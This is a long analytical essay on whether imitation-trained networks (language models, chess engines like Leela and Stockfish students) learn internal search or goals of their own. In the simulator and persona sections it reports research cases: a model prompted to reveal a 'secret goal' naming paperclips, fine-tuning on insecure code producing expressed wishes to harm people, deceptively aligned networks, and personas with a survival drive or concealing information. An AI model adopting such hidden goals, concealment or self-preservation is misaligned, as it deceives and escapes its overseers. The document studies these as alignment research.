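A model can get around the limit by writing out its working. Each token it produces becomes input for the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. With a thousand tokens of working, Gemma 3 27B could carry out a chain of up to about 11.7 million elementary operations.

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time if its chain of thought can grow polynomially with the length of the input. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each part of the chain of thought records one step of the machine, and the transformer finds what is on the tape at a given position by looking up the machine's last visit there. A chain of thought that grows only logarithmically with the length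 of the input adds much less, because the transformer stays within TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) suggests that many sequential problems may need a chain of thought at least proportional to the length of the input.

The effect also appears in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that tested a 6-billion-parameter model on school math problems. The model solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when researchers trained it to give the answer alone. The model was small by current standards, and the written steps also gave it more to learn from, so the gap doesn't measure the depth limit alone.

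Millidge distinguishes optimizers inside a single forward pass from those that form across several passes. A network that writes out its working could support the second kind. It might propose a move in one pass, assess the reply in another, and keep the results in the text. The search would then depend on both the network and its transcript, so someone who examined a single pass would find only part of it.

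A student is more likely to work this way if its training data contains written reasoning. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes thinking a model does in order to predict a person from thinking it does by predicting one. A model that predicts someone's step-by-step reasoning about a news story can reach the right conclusion for the same reasons the person would. A student trained only on the teacher's actions has no such steps to copy.

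### What training finds

Claims about what a predictor "has to" compute often describe a student with the lowest possible loss, which real training doesn't reach. Yudkowsky himself says GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. It will spread its probability over many possible factors, and its loss on those predictions will stay high.

In another comment on the post, Christiano compares this to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of its games, it has learned nothing difficult. A student that had to predict the hidden move and couldn't break the encryption would stay at a loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, even though the lowest possible loss is zero.

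Prediction is more feasible in chess, where searching can reduce the loss. Suppose a student's heuristics give the engine's move a probability of 0.9 in 95% of positions, but only 0.1 in the other 5%, where a search is needed to find it. The average loss is 0.215, and more than half of that comes from the hard positions. If the student searched well enough to reach 0.9 there too, its loss would fall to 0.105. However, gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, so it may never produce this search if a partial version doesn't reduce the loss. Using the same parameters for better heuristics might also reduce the loss more. A similar caution applies to written working. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves that a transformer could use intermediate steps, but this doesn't prove that it can learn to use them well.

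In a related step of his post, Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being an actual human. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that human brains also try to predict their sensory inputs, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. A physicist looking for the Higgs boson, for instance, has to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Because both tasks have unlimited difficulty, he thinks the differences between the two systems must come from their inputs, architectures and resource limits rather than from the difficulty of their tasks. He added that what a loss function rewards reveals very little about what a system will do. For example, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but the prize doesn't give them the ability to do it.

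Yudkowsky answered that he was addressing people who think a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text's authors. He agreed that the model's task isn't harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. In later comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a defender restated the point in terms of the slope of the loss, arguing that a model at a human level of ability can still lower its loss by getting better at prediction. Kulveit didn't dispute this, and his remaining objection was to the original step. Another reviewer complained that the title is a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument is only about their training task.

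The point about the slope is correct, and it answers the people Yudkowsky had in mind. But it only gives the direction in which training pushes. To argue that a student will contain a search, we also need to know how far training gets and whether search is the most efficient way to get there. Kulveit thinks a predictor with limited resources would often waste them by modeling a person's random errors, but that the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process behind them. The same could hold for a teacher's search if no more efficient method predicts its moves.

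The argument also depends on whether "new" situations are fresh cases from the training distribution or cases outside it. Shortcuts are most likely to fail in situations unlike the recordings, as in the changed counter game, but the loss covers only the training distribution, where a shortcut may be good enough even on fresh cases. Shah made a similar point in his exchange with the commenter. If a human teacher's imitator met a kind of resource that the data never covered, current methods would make it extrapolate somehow, and it might collect the resource, ignore it or burn it. The premises about prediction and training therefore support each other only when the training distribution is varied enough that shortcuts fail on fresh cases from it.

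### The claim that survives

The argument still supports the weaker claim that if a student matches a searching teacher on many new cases, and neither stored answers nor any shortcut that would fit in the network could explain the match, then the student does at least part of a search, either in its layers or in the reasoning it writes out. Nobody can list every possible shortcut, so in practice a match can only be stronger or weaker evidence of search.

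Better training data would make that evidence stronger. Suppose each situation in the counter game includes a pile of up to 1,000 counters and a list of how many a player may take, chosen from the numbers 1 to 20. The 1,048,575 possible lists make about a billion situations, so a student could train on only a small fraction of them. Taking the remainder after dividing by four would no longer work in general. For example, if players may take one, three or four counters, the player to move loses from piles of 2, 7, 9, 14 and 16, and other lists give other patterns. Each situation could also specify the objective, such as taking the last counter or avoiding it.

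To match the teacher on new cases, the student would have to work out which piles are lost under the stated rules and objective, then choose a move that leaves the opponent with one of them. If it chose by comparing moves, it would be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Some shortcuts would still work, because the lost piles for any fixed list eventually repeat in a cycle, and a student might learn the most common cycles. Testing it on lists with long cycles would help detect this. The obvious general method goes through the piles one at a time, so a student using it without writing out its steps should do worse as the piles get larger.

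Recordings of a single chess engine only partly meet this standard. They contain far too many positions to memorize, but the rules and the objective never change. Text from the internet is more varied, since its writers pursue many goals and often state them. But even the ideal student of the counter game would take its objective from each input, playing to win or to lose as the input specified. The argument gives no reason to expect it to carry either goal over to the next game.

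## The view that the student only simulates the teacher

The ideal student of the counter game can produce goal-directed play without keeping a goal of its own. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that we should think of language models in general this way. On this view, a model trained to predict text is a simulator, and the goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates in a particular context.

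### The rule and the agents it generates

In one comparison, janus likens a language model to the Game of Life, where a fixed rule switches the squares of a grid on or off at each step, depending on their neighbors. Some starting patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, while others stay in place, but the rule itself doesn't travel. In a language model, the learned probabilities are the rule, the text so far is the state of the grid, and each new token is a step. If the text is a story about a prisoner planning an escape, the model continues the plan, but it would just as readily continue the plans of the guard who stops him.

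From this, janus concludes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, at any skill level up to the limit of the predictor's own power. An accurate model of bad chess players will lose at chess. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's point that a predictor may need more ability than the authors it predicts, because the limit is the predictor's power rather than the authors' ability.

janus sees nothing in training that would make the model an agent whose goal is to predict well. Such an agent would have reasons to make future text easier to predict and to stop people from switching it off. During training, the model predicts the next token of a recorded text and receives a loss, but its prediction never changes the text that follows. The loss measures each prediction directly, regardless of what it leads to. The same is true of a student cloned from a chess engine.

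This argument is about what training rewards, so it can't rule out a goal that arises as a by-product. janus calls a model a simulator only to the extent that it has no objective that competes with prediction. This definition excludes the deceptively aligned network that Hubinger and colleagues describe. The view assumes, but does not show, that the student has no such objective.

Calling the network a "simulator" also doesn't settle what it computes internally. In a discussion of the essay, one commenter distinguished two readings of the word. On the first, generating text is a simulation because each output changes the text and the model continues from the changed text. On the second, the network contains a working model of the world that produced the text and runs it forward to make each prediction. The commenter accepted only the first reading, which conflicts with the claim that the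 student has adopted the teacher's goal but not with the claim that the student searches. A network could search for good moves on behalf of whichever player it is predicting.

### Authors and roles

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the more testable claim that a language model predicting text sometimes infers some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's likely author, and that these inferences influence what it writes next.

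To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and the third type believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with the third type. Early in an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

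The network's articles contradict one another, so Andreas concludes that the network isn't an agent with a coherent set of beliefs, although it can imitate one within an article. He finds a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with real text, which trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews.

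Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots as playing roles. They add that a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. If the person gives up, asks for the answer and then has the chatbot generate that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies equally well. (It could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes.)

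Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot's character is open in the same way. They mainly discuss base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, and they hold that a base model has no beliefs or goals of its own. If they are right, repeatedly sampling continuations of a conversation that fits both an honest car dealer and a swindler should produce some that are honest and some that are not.

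### Testing the view

If a student only simulates, its apparent goal should change when the context suggests a different author. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that later stages of training encouraged this goal. They think the model took it from stories about AI because the phrase called for a secret goal.

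A simulator should also play as badly as a weak teacher, even when it could play better. Weak play alone shows only that training worked, because a low loss requires matching the teacher's blunders. It is more informative to test whether the student can play better than it does.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on Maia-2, a chess network that takes the players' ratings as input and predicts what a person at that level would play. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Then they trained classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the rating.

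Next, they retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. Best-move accuracy for ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating. The network's internal activity therefore contained much of the information needed for the better move even while it was playing badly.

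However, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. The researchers had also selected positions that the network could already solve at its highest rating, and their concepts describe the current board, not plans several moves deep. The experiment shows that the network has unused knowledge in familiar types of position, but not that it performs a hidden search.

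Maia-2 receives the player's rating as a label. Other chess models have to infer who is playing from the moves, and *Transcendence* (2024) finds that the internal activity of one such model reflects the identity of the players as well as who is ahead. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a pattern associated with skilled players to a model's internal activity raised its win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish by up to 2.6 times from randomized positions, but only slightly from the standard starting position. A randomized position may resemble one reached by poor players, which would explain why the model had more unused ability there.

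The simulator view also implies that no single goal should persist across contexts. Marks and colleagues tested this with a prompt in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks the model should do. In other tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had favored one of the tasks, such as a simple probability question, and disfavored the other, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model then had to continue the user's text and say how the coin landed. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result a probability of about 50%, whichever task it led to. This fits the prediction, although a base model might have persistent preferences that these tasks don't bring out.

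### One teacher or many

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on data from many people. janus notes that "behavior cloning" usually implies a single demonstrator, and asks whether a simulator would still differ from an agent if all its training data came from one agent that pursued a reward. janus leaves the question open, but a small example helps answer it.

Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a long corridor with a coin at one end and a flag at the other. The two objects swap ends at random between runs. Some walkers want the coin and others want the flag, and each steps toward its object 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time. In the mixed dataset, half of the runs come from each kind of walker, without labels. In the single-teacher dataset, every run comes from a walker that wants the coin. Let $g$ stand for the kind of walker, $\pi_g$ for its policy, and $h$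 for the steps it has taken so far. The best possible student then predicts

$$\pi(a \mid s, h) = \sum_g P(g \mid h)\,\pi_g(a \mid s)$$

The student infers how likely each kind of walker is from the steps so far, and averages their policies, weighted by those probabilities. After one step toward the coin, the walker is nine times as likely to be seeking the coin as the flag. The probability that the next step is also toward the coin is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

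| Steps so far | Chance that the next step is toward the coin, mixed dataset | Same chance, single-teacher dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| One toward the coin | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Two toward the coin | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Two toward the flag | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Training on the mixed dataset rewards the student for working out who is walking. A student that never did so would give each direction a probability of 50% at every step and have a loss of 0.69, while one that has identified the walker has a loss of about 0.33. The simulator view's predictions all hold for the student that identifies the walker. It heads for the coin or the flag depending on the earlier steps, and neither goal persists from one run to the next.

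With the single-teacher dataset, the sum has only one term, and the best student predicts exactly what its teacher would do. Two steps toward the flag can only be slips, so the student still predicts that the next step will be toward the coin. Contrary to the simulator view, its apparent goal persists in every situation that the recordings cover. In those situations, a simulator of the teacher and a copy of the teacher therefore behave the same way. They could differ only in what the network computes and in what it does outside the recordings.

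There is also no reason to expect this student to have hidden skill. The network in *Playing Dumb* had to predict strong players as well as weak ones, so it needed knowledge that it didn't use at low ratings. A student of one weak teacher doesn't have to predict stronger play. It can still outperform the teacher if it always takes the step it rates most probable, because this avoids the teacher's occasional slips. *Transcendence* argues that chess models can likewise outperform the players they learned from. But such gains have limits. janus said that the Decision Transformer, a model that imitates recorded behavior, had achieved leading results from random recordings. A researcher who had tested it replied that it performed only 4% as well with random data as with expert data.

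The chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues are close to the single-teacher case, since Stockfish always plays to win. Other teachers are harder to classify. One person can want different things on different days, and recordings of a chatbot that follows instructions may reflect as many goals as its users have. The contrast depends on how many goals the data contain and whether the context shows which one is active, and the number of teachers is only a rough guide to that.

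A student may also have learned from many authors before it trains on a narrow dataset. Marks and colleagues summarize experiments in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

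Marks and colleagues propose that training makes the model's character more like someone who would give the recorded replies. Slipping flaws into another person's code suggests malice in a way that supplying them on request doesn't. If this is right, a pretrained student's inference about who is acting still matters even if the narrow data have only one author, because the student can fill gaps in those data with traits of a character it learned about in pretraining.

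### Simulated agents with real effects

One objection to the simulator view is that a simulated agent can do real damage if it has access to email or a bank account. Shanahan and colleagues accept this. They write that someone who has sent money to a swindler would take little comfort in learning that the swindler was only a role, and that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a system can act in the world.

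A defender can reply that the view allows for simulated agents to act. It explains where their goals come from and predicts that those goals will disappear when the context changes. This is useful to someone who controls the context, but less useful when a system runs for a long time on its own, because its earlier outputs then make up much of the context and remain evidence of the same character. In the mixed corridor, two steps toward the coin already make it 99% likely that the walker wants the coin. A simulated goal can therefore last as long as the record of its pursuit stays in the context, although a predictor that acts on its own outputs may also come to act differently from the agent it predicts.

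### Goals that the authors share

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that imitating people can by itself create dangerous agents. People have goals, so a model that imitates their writing should absorb those goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power, along with their skills. Even if the prompt doesn't mention a goal, the model may infer that a certain type of person would have it and write what that person would write. A model trained by imitation can also exceed human ability, because it learns from nearly all written text, can use software tools, and can run as many copies that exchange information quickly.

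Much of this is compatible with the simulator view. Bengio and colleagues also say that context evokes a particular persona, and they hold that a system can model agents without being an agent. As an alternative, they propose an AI that explains human behavior instead of imitating it. They object to turning a predictor's guesses about what a person would do into actions in the world.

Their argument becomes a stronger challenge if nearly all the human authors share a goal. Suppose the corridor has a pit that both kinds of walker avoid. The student trained on the mixed dataset will then avoid the pit whatever it infers about the walker, just as a student with one teacher would. If almost every human author wants to survive, a simulated desire to survive could likewise persist across contexts, even as the model switches between characters.

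It is less clear how far this applies to AI systems. Some fictional characters accept death, and a character that is an AI may not resemble the human authors in this respect. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct would try to preserve. It might be the hardware, all current conversations, or only the present one. Still, many stories portray AI systems that fight to survive, and both groups of researchers worry about models acting out such roles.

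### Training that fixes one character

Companies train base models further before releasing them, partly by rewarding preferred replies. Shanahan and colleagues warn that this stage, called post-training, may start to break down the distinction between a simulator and its characters. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then mostly deal with the Assistant.

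Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits. A 2025 study found a pattern associated with being an AI assistant. The same pattern was already present in the corresponding base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional people. This suggests that post-training reuses characters the base model could already simulate.

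The coin-flip test counts against treating the finished model as a neutral predictor. In the version with the probability question and the water supply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's text with the result that led to the question 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, which its base model had not done. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had influenced text outside its own role. But the effect has limits. When the later model Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model would.

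Marks and colleagues describe a range of explanations. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals itself, although the Assistant's traits can also appear in other text the network generates. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to pursue them. They don't think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing about events after 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system as a whole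 still conceals information it could have given. If post-training rewarded keeping users engaged, the switching could serve that goal even if none of the characters had it.

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what cloning alone would do. Reinforcement learning can also produce agents that aren't based on a human character, such as the programs that learned chess and Go without human games. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for agency that doesn't come from a character. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but their account didn't seem to them to have become a worse guide to how AI assistants behave.

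## How much of a chess engine's search a single network can absorb

Programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero choose moves by combining a neural network with a search through future positions. Training pushes the network to reproduce the search's results, and researchers can then test how well the network plays without the search. The drop in strength shows how much of the search's benefit the network has not absorbed. It does not distinguish between a network that looks ahead internally and one that has learned patterns that give the same answers.

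### Training a network on its own search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-implementation of it. Both follow the method of an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes in detail. For each position, the network produces a policy and a value, which is an estimate of who will win.

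The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both. It runs hundreds of simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet, has the network evaluate that position, and adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for choosing moves along the way. Leaving aside a detail for unvisited positions, each simulation takes the move with the highest value of

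$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far after move $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N(s)$ is the number of times it has visited the position, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for the move, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have led to good results, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

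Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its favorite wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply to the favorite, so that move's average falls and later simulations go elsewhere. After 800 simulations, the visit counts might be 200, 500 and 100. Dividing by 800 gives the training target $\pi^*$, which is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, AlphaGo Zero's loss for one position is

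$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The second term is the behavioral cloning loss, with the search as the teacher. In the example, it falls from 1.13 to 0.90 as the network learns to match the visit counts. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

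The teacher stays the same in ordinary cloning, but AlphaGo Zero's teacher contains an earlier version of the student, so it gets stronger whenever the student does. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as becoming its own teacher. The value output also learns from the results of games, which gives the network direct information about winning that a student cloned only from moves doesn't get.

### Strength without the search

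On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent expects to score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, so a 200-point lead means a score of about 75%. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network alone by having it always play its most probable move. It reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European Go champion in 2015. The full system, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

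Other programs show the same pattern. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament with and without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated ratings for the Go program KataGo. Braun trained a small chess network for 2.5 days on one eight-GPU machine.

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Search per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
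| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | Silver and colleagues |
| KataGo (Go) | 2,738 | 4,500 | 512 simulations | *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, T82 network (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Braun's network (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | Braun |

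Each source uses its own rating scale, so ratings from different sources aren't comparable. The "without search" column covers play by the policy alone. A program that instead evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best is searching one move deep. Searching this way raised Leela's rating in the tournament from 2,292 to 2,418, and Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the typical gain on puzzles at about 150 points.

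Some of the gap in Braun's case arises because the program searched far longer in play than in training, where each search had between 300 and 800 simulations. But with only 100 simulations per move, the program still played at a rating of 2,456, about 800 points above the network alone. The network had therefore not absorbed even the searches it was trained on. Even without search, the network was fairly strong, scoring 44% against a version of Stockfish limited to 1,000 positions per move. Good judgment of the current position can replace a lot of searching, so this score doesn't imply that the network itself examined anything like 1,000 positions.

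The gap may also reflect what the network is trained to do. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) argues that AlphaZero learns a policy just good enough for the search to build on. Another training method in that work also reached optimal play with search, but without search its network was significantly stronger than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's gap is therefore a poor guide to how much search a network could absorb.

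Leela's networks have improved since the one in the table. Its developers moved from convolutional networks, which combine information from neighboring squares, to transformers. *Transformer Progress* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the policy of the BT4 transformer is 270 points stronger than that of Leela's best convolutional network, though BT4 has fewer parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its transformer design added over 100 points to the full engine, which later beat Stockfish in major tournaments. But better networks have not made search redundant. In KataGo, more simulations improved weak and strong networks by similar amounts.

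### Learning from Stockfish

The 2024 experiment by Ruoss and colleagues is a cleaner test, because its teacher was a fixed program that contained no copy of the student. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the system evaluates each legal move with one run of the network and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

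The best-known results from this work therefore belong to students that predict values, not to clones. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks of each kind on 40 million examples, the value predictors played about 250 points better than the clone. Yet in another comparison, a clone chose Stockfish's move in 56.7% of ordinary test positions, and a network that predicted the value of positions did so in 58.5%. The clone's much larger deficit on puzzles, reported earlier, suggests that average agreement hides errors in the positions that decide games. (A puzzle also counts as solved only if every move is right, which magnifies small differences.)

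The largest value predictor solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But against other programs on Lichess, the same network reached only 2,299. In the researchers' tournament, its rating was 412 points below its teacher's, which implies a score of less than 10% against it.

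Some of the network's failures had little to do with search. It saw only the current board, so it couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. In completely won positions, many moves had a predicted value near 100%, and the network could switch between plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a rule for each problem, one of which let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves when they were all winning. The ratings therefore reflect a little help from search.

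When the network lost to another program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder, according to strong human players who reviewed the games. In one game, it captured on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop after a simple pawn move. A search only a few half-moves deep would normally catch this kind of mistake.

Giving the teacher more time didn't help the student. A small student trained on Stockfish's 50-millisecond estimates solved 84.0% of the puzzles, and one trained on 500-millisecond estimates solved 83.3%. The students were evidently too weak to benefit from the teacher's deeper search.

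Later networks, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), matched these students with 30 times less computation by using a better representation of how squares relate to each other. They also recognized trapped pieces and fortresses (defensive setups that an attacker can't break through), which leading search engines often misjudge. A student without search can therefore judge some kinds of positions better than a search engine, even if it is weaker overall.

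### Unusual positions and changed rules

A student that only knows familiar patterns should have trouble with arrangements of pieces it has never seen. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this on a 270-million-parameter network cloned from Stockfish's moves. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Both can arise in real games, because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece. They then tested the student on such positions and on stranger ones.

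| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

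The student's ability to play legal moves carried over to the unusual puzzles much better than its ability to find good ones. Its only illegal moves there involved pinned pieces, which a player may not move because this would expose the king. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained a pin.

The drop in quality is harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has several winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. In the puzzles, any move but the right one makes the position considerably worse, and the student's agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three percentage points. The student therefore handled mildly unusual positions well when there was a clear best move, but failed almost completely with a dozen knights on the board.

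Shuffled starting positions allow many good first moves, so low agreement there is also weak evidence. The moves the student chose are more informative. It advanced the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 267. These moves are common in ordinary chess, and the student seems to have carried them over without adjusting for where the other pieces stood.

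This weakness also affected whole games. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the student scored 61% in ordinary chess but 36% in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the opening moves of the Chess960 games. Against programs on Lichess, the smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,054 in ordinary chess but 1,539 in Chess960. The student of Mészáros and colleagues did about equally well in both on Lichess, with ratings of 1,550 in ordinary chess and 1,571 in Chess960, but people made up 57% of its opponents in Chess960 and only 14% in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides.

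The student also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants, it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, and finished last. Its wins as Black don't show that it had adopted the new objective, since capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. Its losses are also weak evidence against internal search, because the student received only the board, not the new rules. Fairy-Stockfish has Horde's objective built in, and ordinary Stockfish can't play the variant at all.

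### Depth, size and the remaining gap

If a student searched internally, extra layers should let it follow longer lines of play. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in small networks while keeping the number of parameters constant. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The drop at 4 layers suggests that individual training runs are unreliable, but depth helped up to about 8 layers and made little difference after that. A short internal search could produce this result, and so could a pattern recognizer that needs several layers to combine what it detects.

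Of their three main networks, the 9-million and 136-million ones both have 8 layers, but the larger is four times as wide. The 270-million network keeps that width and doubles the layers to 16. In their tournament, the extra width added 234 points and the extra depth only 40. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a newer chess transformer, rated the same three networks against Stockfish at 2,403, 2,584 and 2,505, so the deepest ranked below the 136-million one. An explicit search keeps improving for much longer as it grows. Braun's program gained over 300 points when its search went from 1,000 to 100,000 simulations per move.

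This favors amortization over a long internal search, because extra width gives a network more room for patterns but no extra sequential steps. The evidence is moderate at best, because a wider network could also examine more lines in parallel, and the deepest of the three networks may have needed more training steps than the other two but got the same number.

The networks also make tactical blunders, so they probably don't check every line even a few half-moves deep. A student that did so reliably would rarely lose a piece to a simple reply. The networks might still follow a few promising lines in some positions and rely on patterns in the rest. A rating averages over all positions, so testing for selective look-ahead requires examining the network's internal computation as it chooses a move.

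## Look-ahead inside networks trained on search results

The chess network that researchers have examined most closely for look-ahead is T82, the Leela network in the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues. It suits the question because its developers used search as the teacher, training it on the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

T82 is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats the tokens of a text. Each square has its own activations (a list of numbers) in each of the 15 layers. Information about a move is usually stored on the squares the move involves, so researchers know where to look for moves the network hasn't played yet.

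### Finding positions that need look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected positions that probably require looking ahead, since many good moves don't. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded every puzzle in which a tiny 390,000-parameter Leela network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Then they kept the puzzles in which T82 gave each correct move by the player at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

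In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Without the rook move, White would just have lost a knight. Such sacrifices are common in the selected set. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to.

### Future moves inside the network

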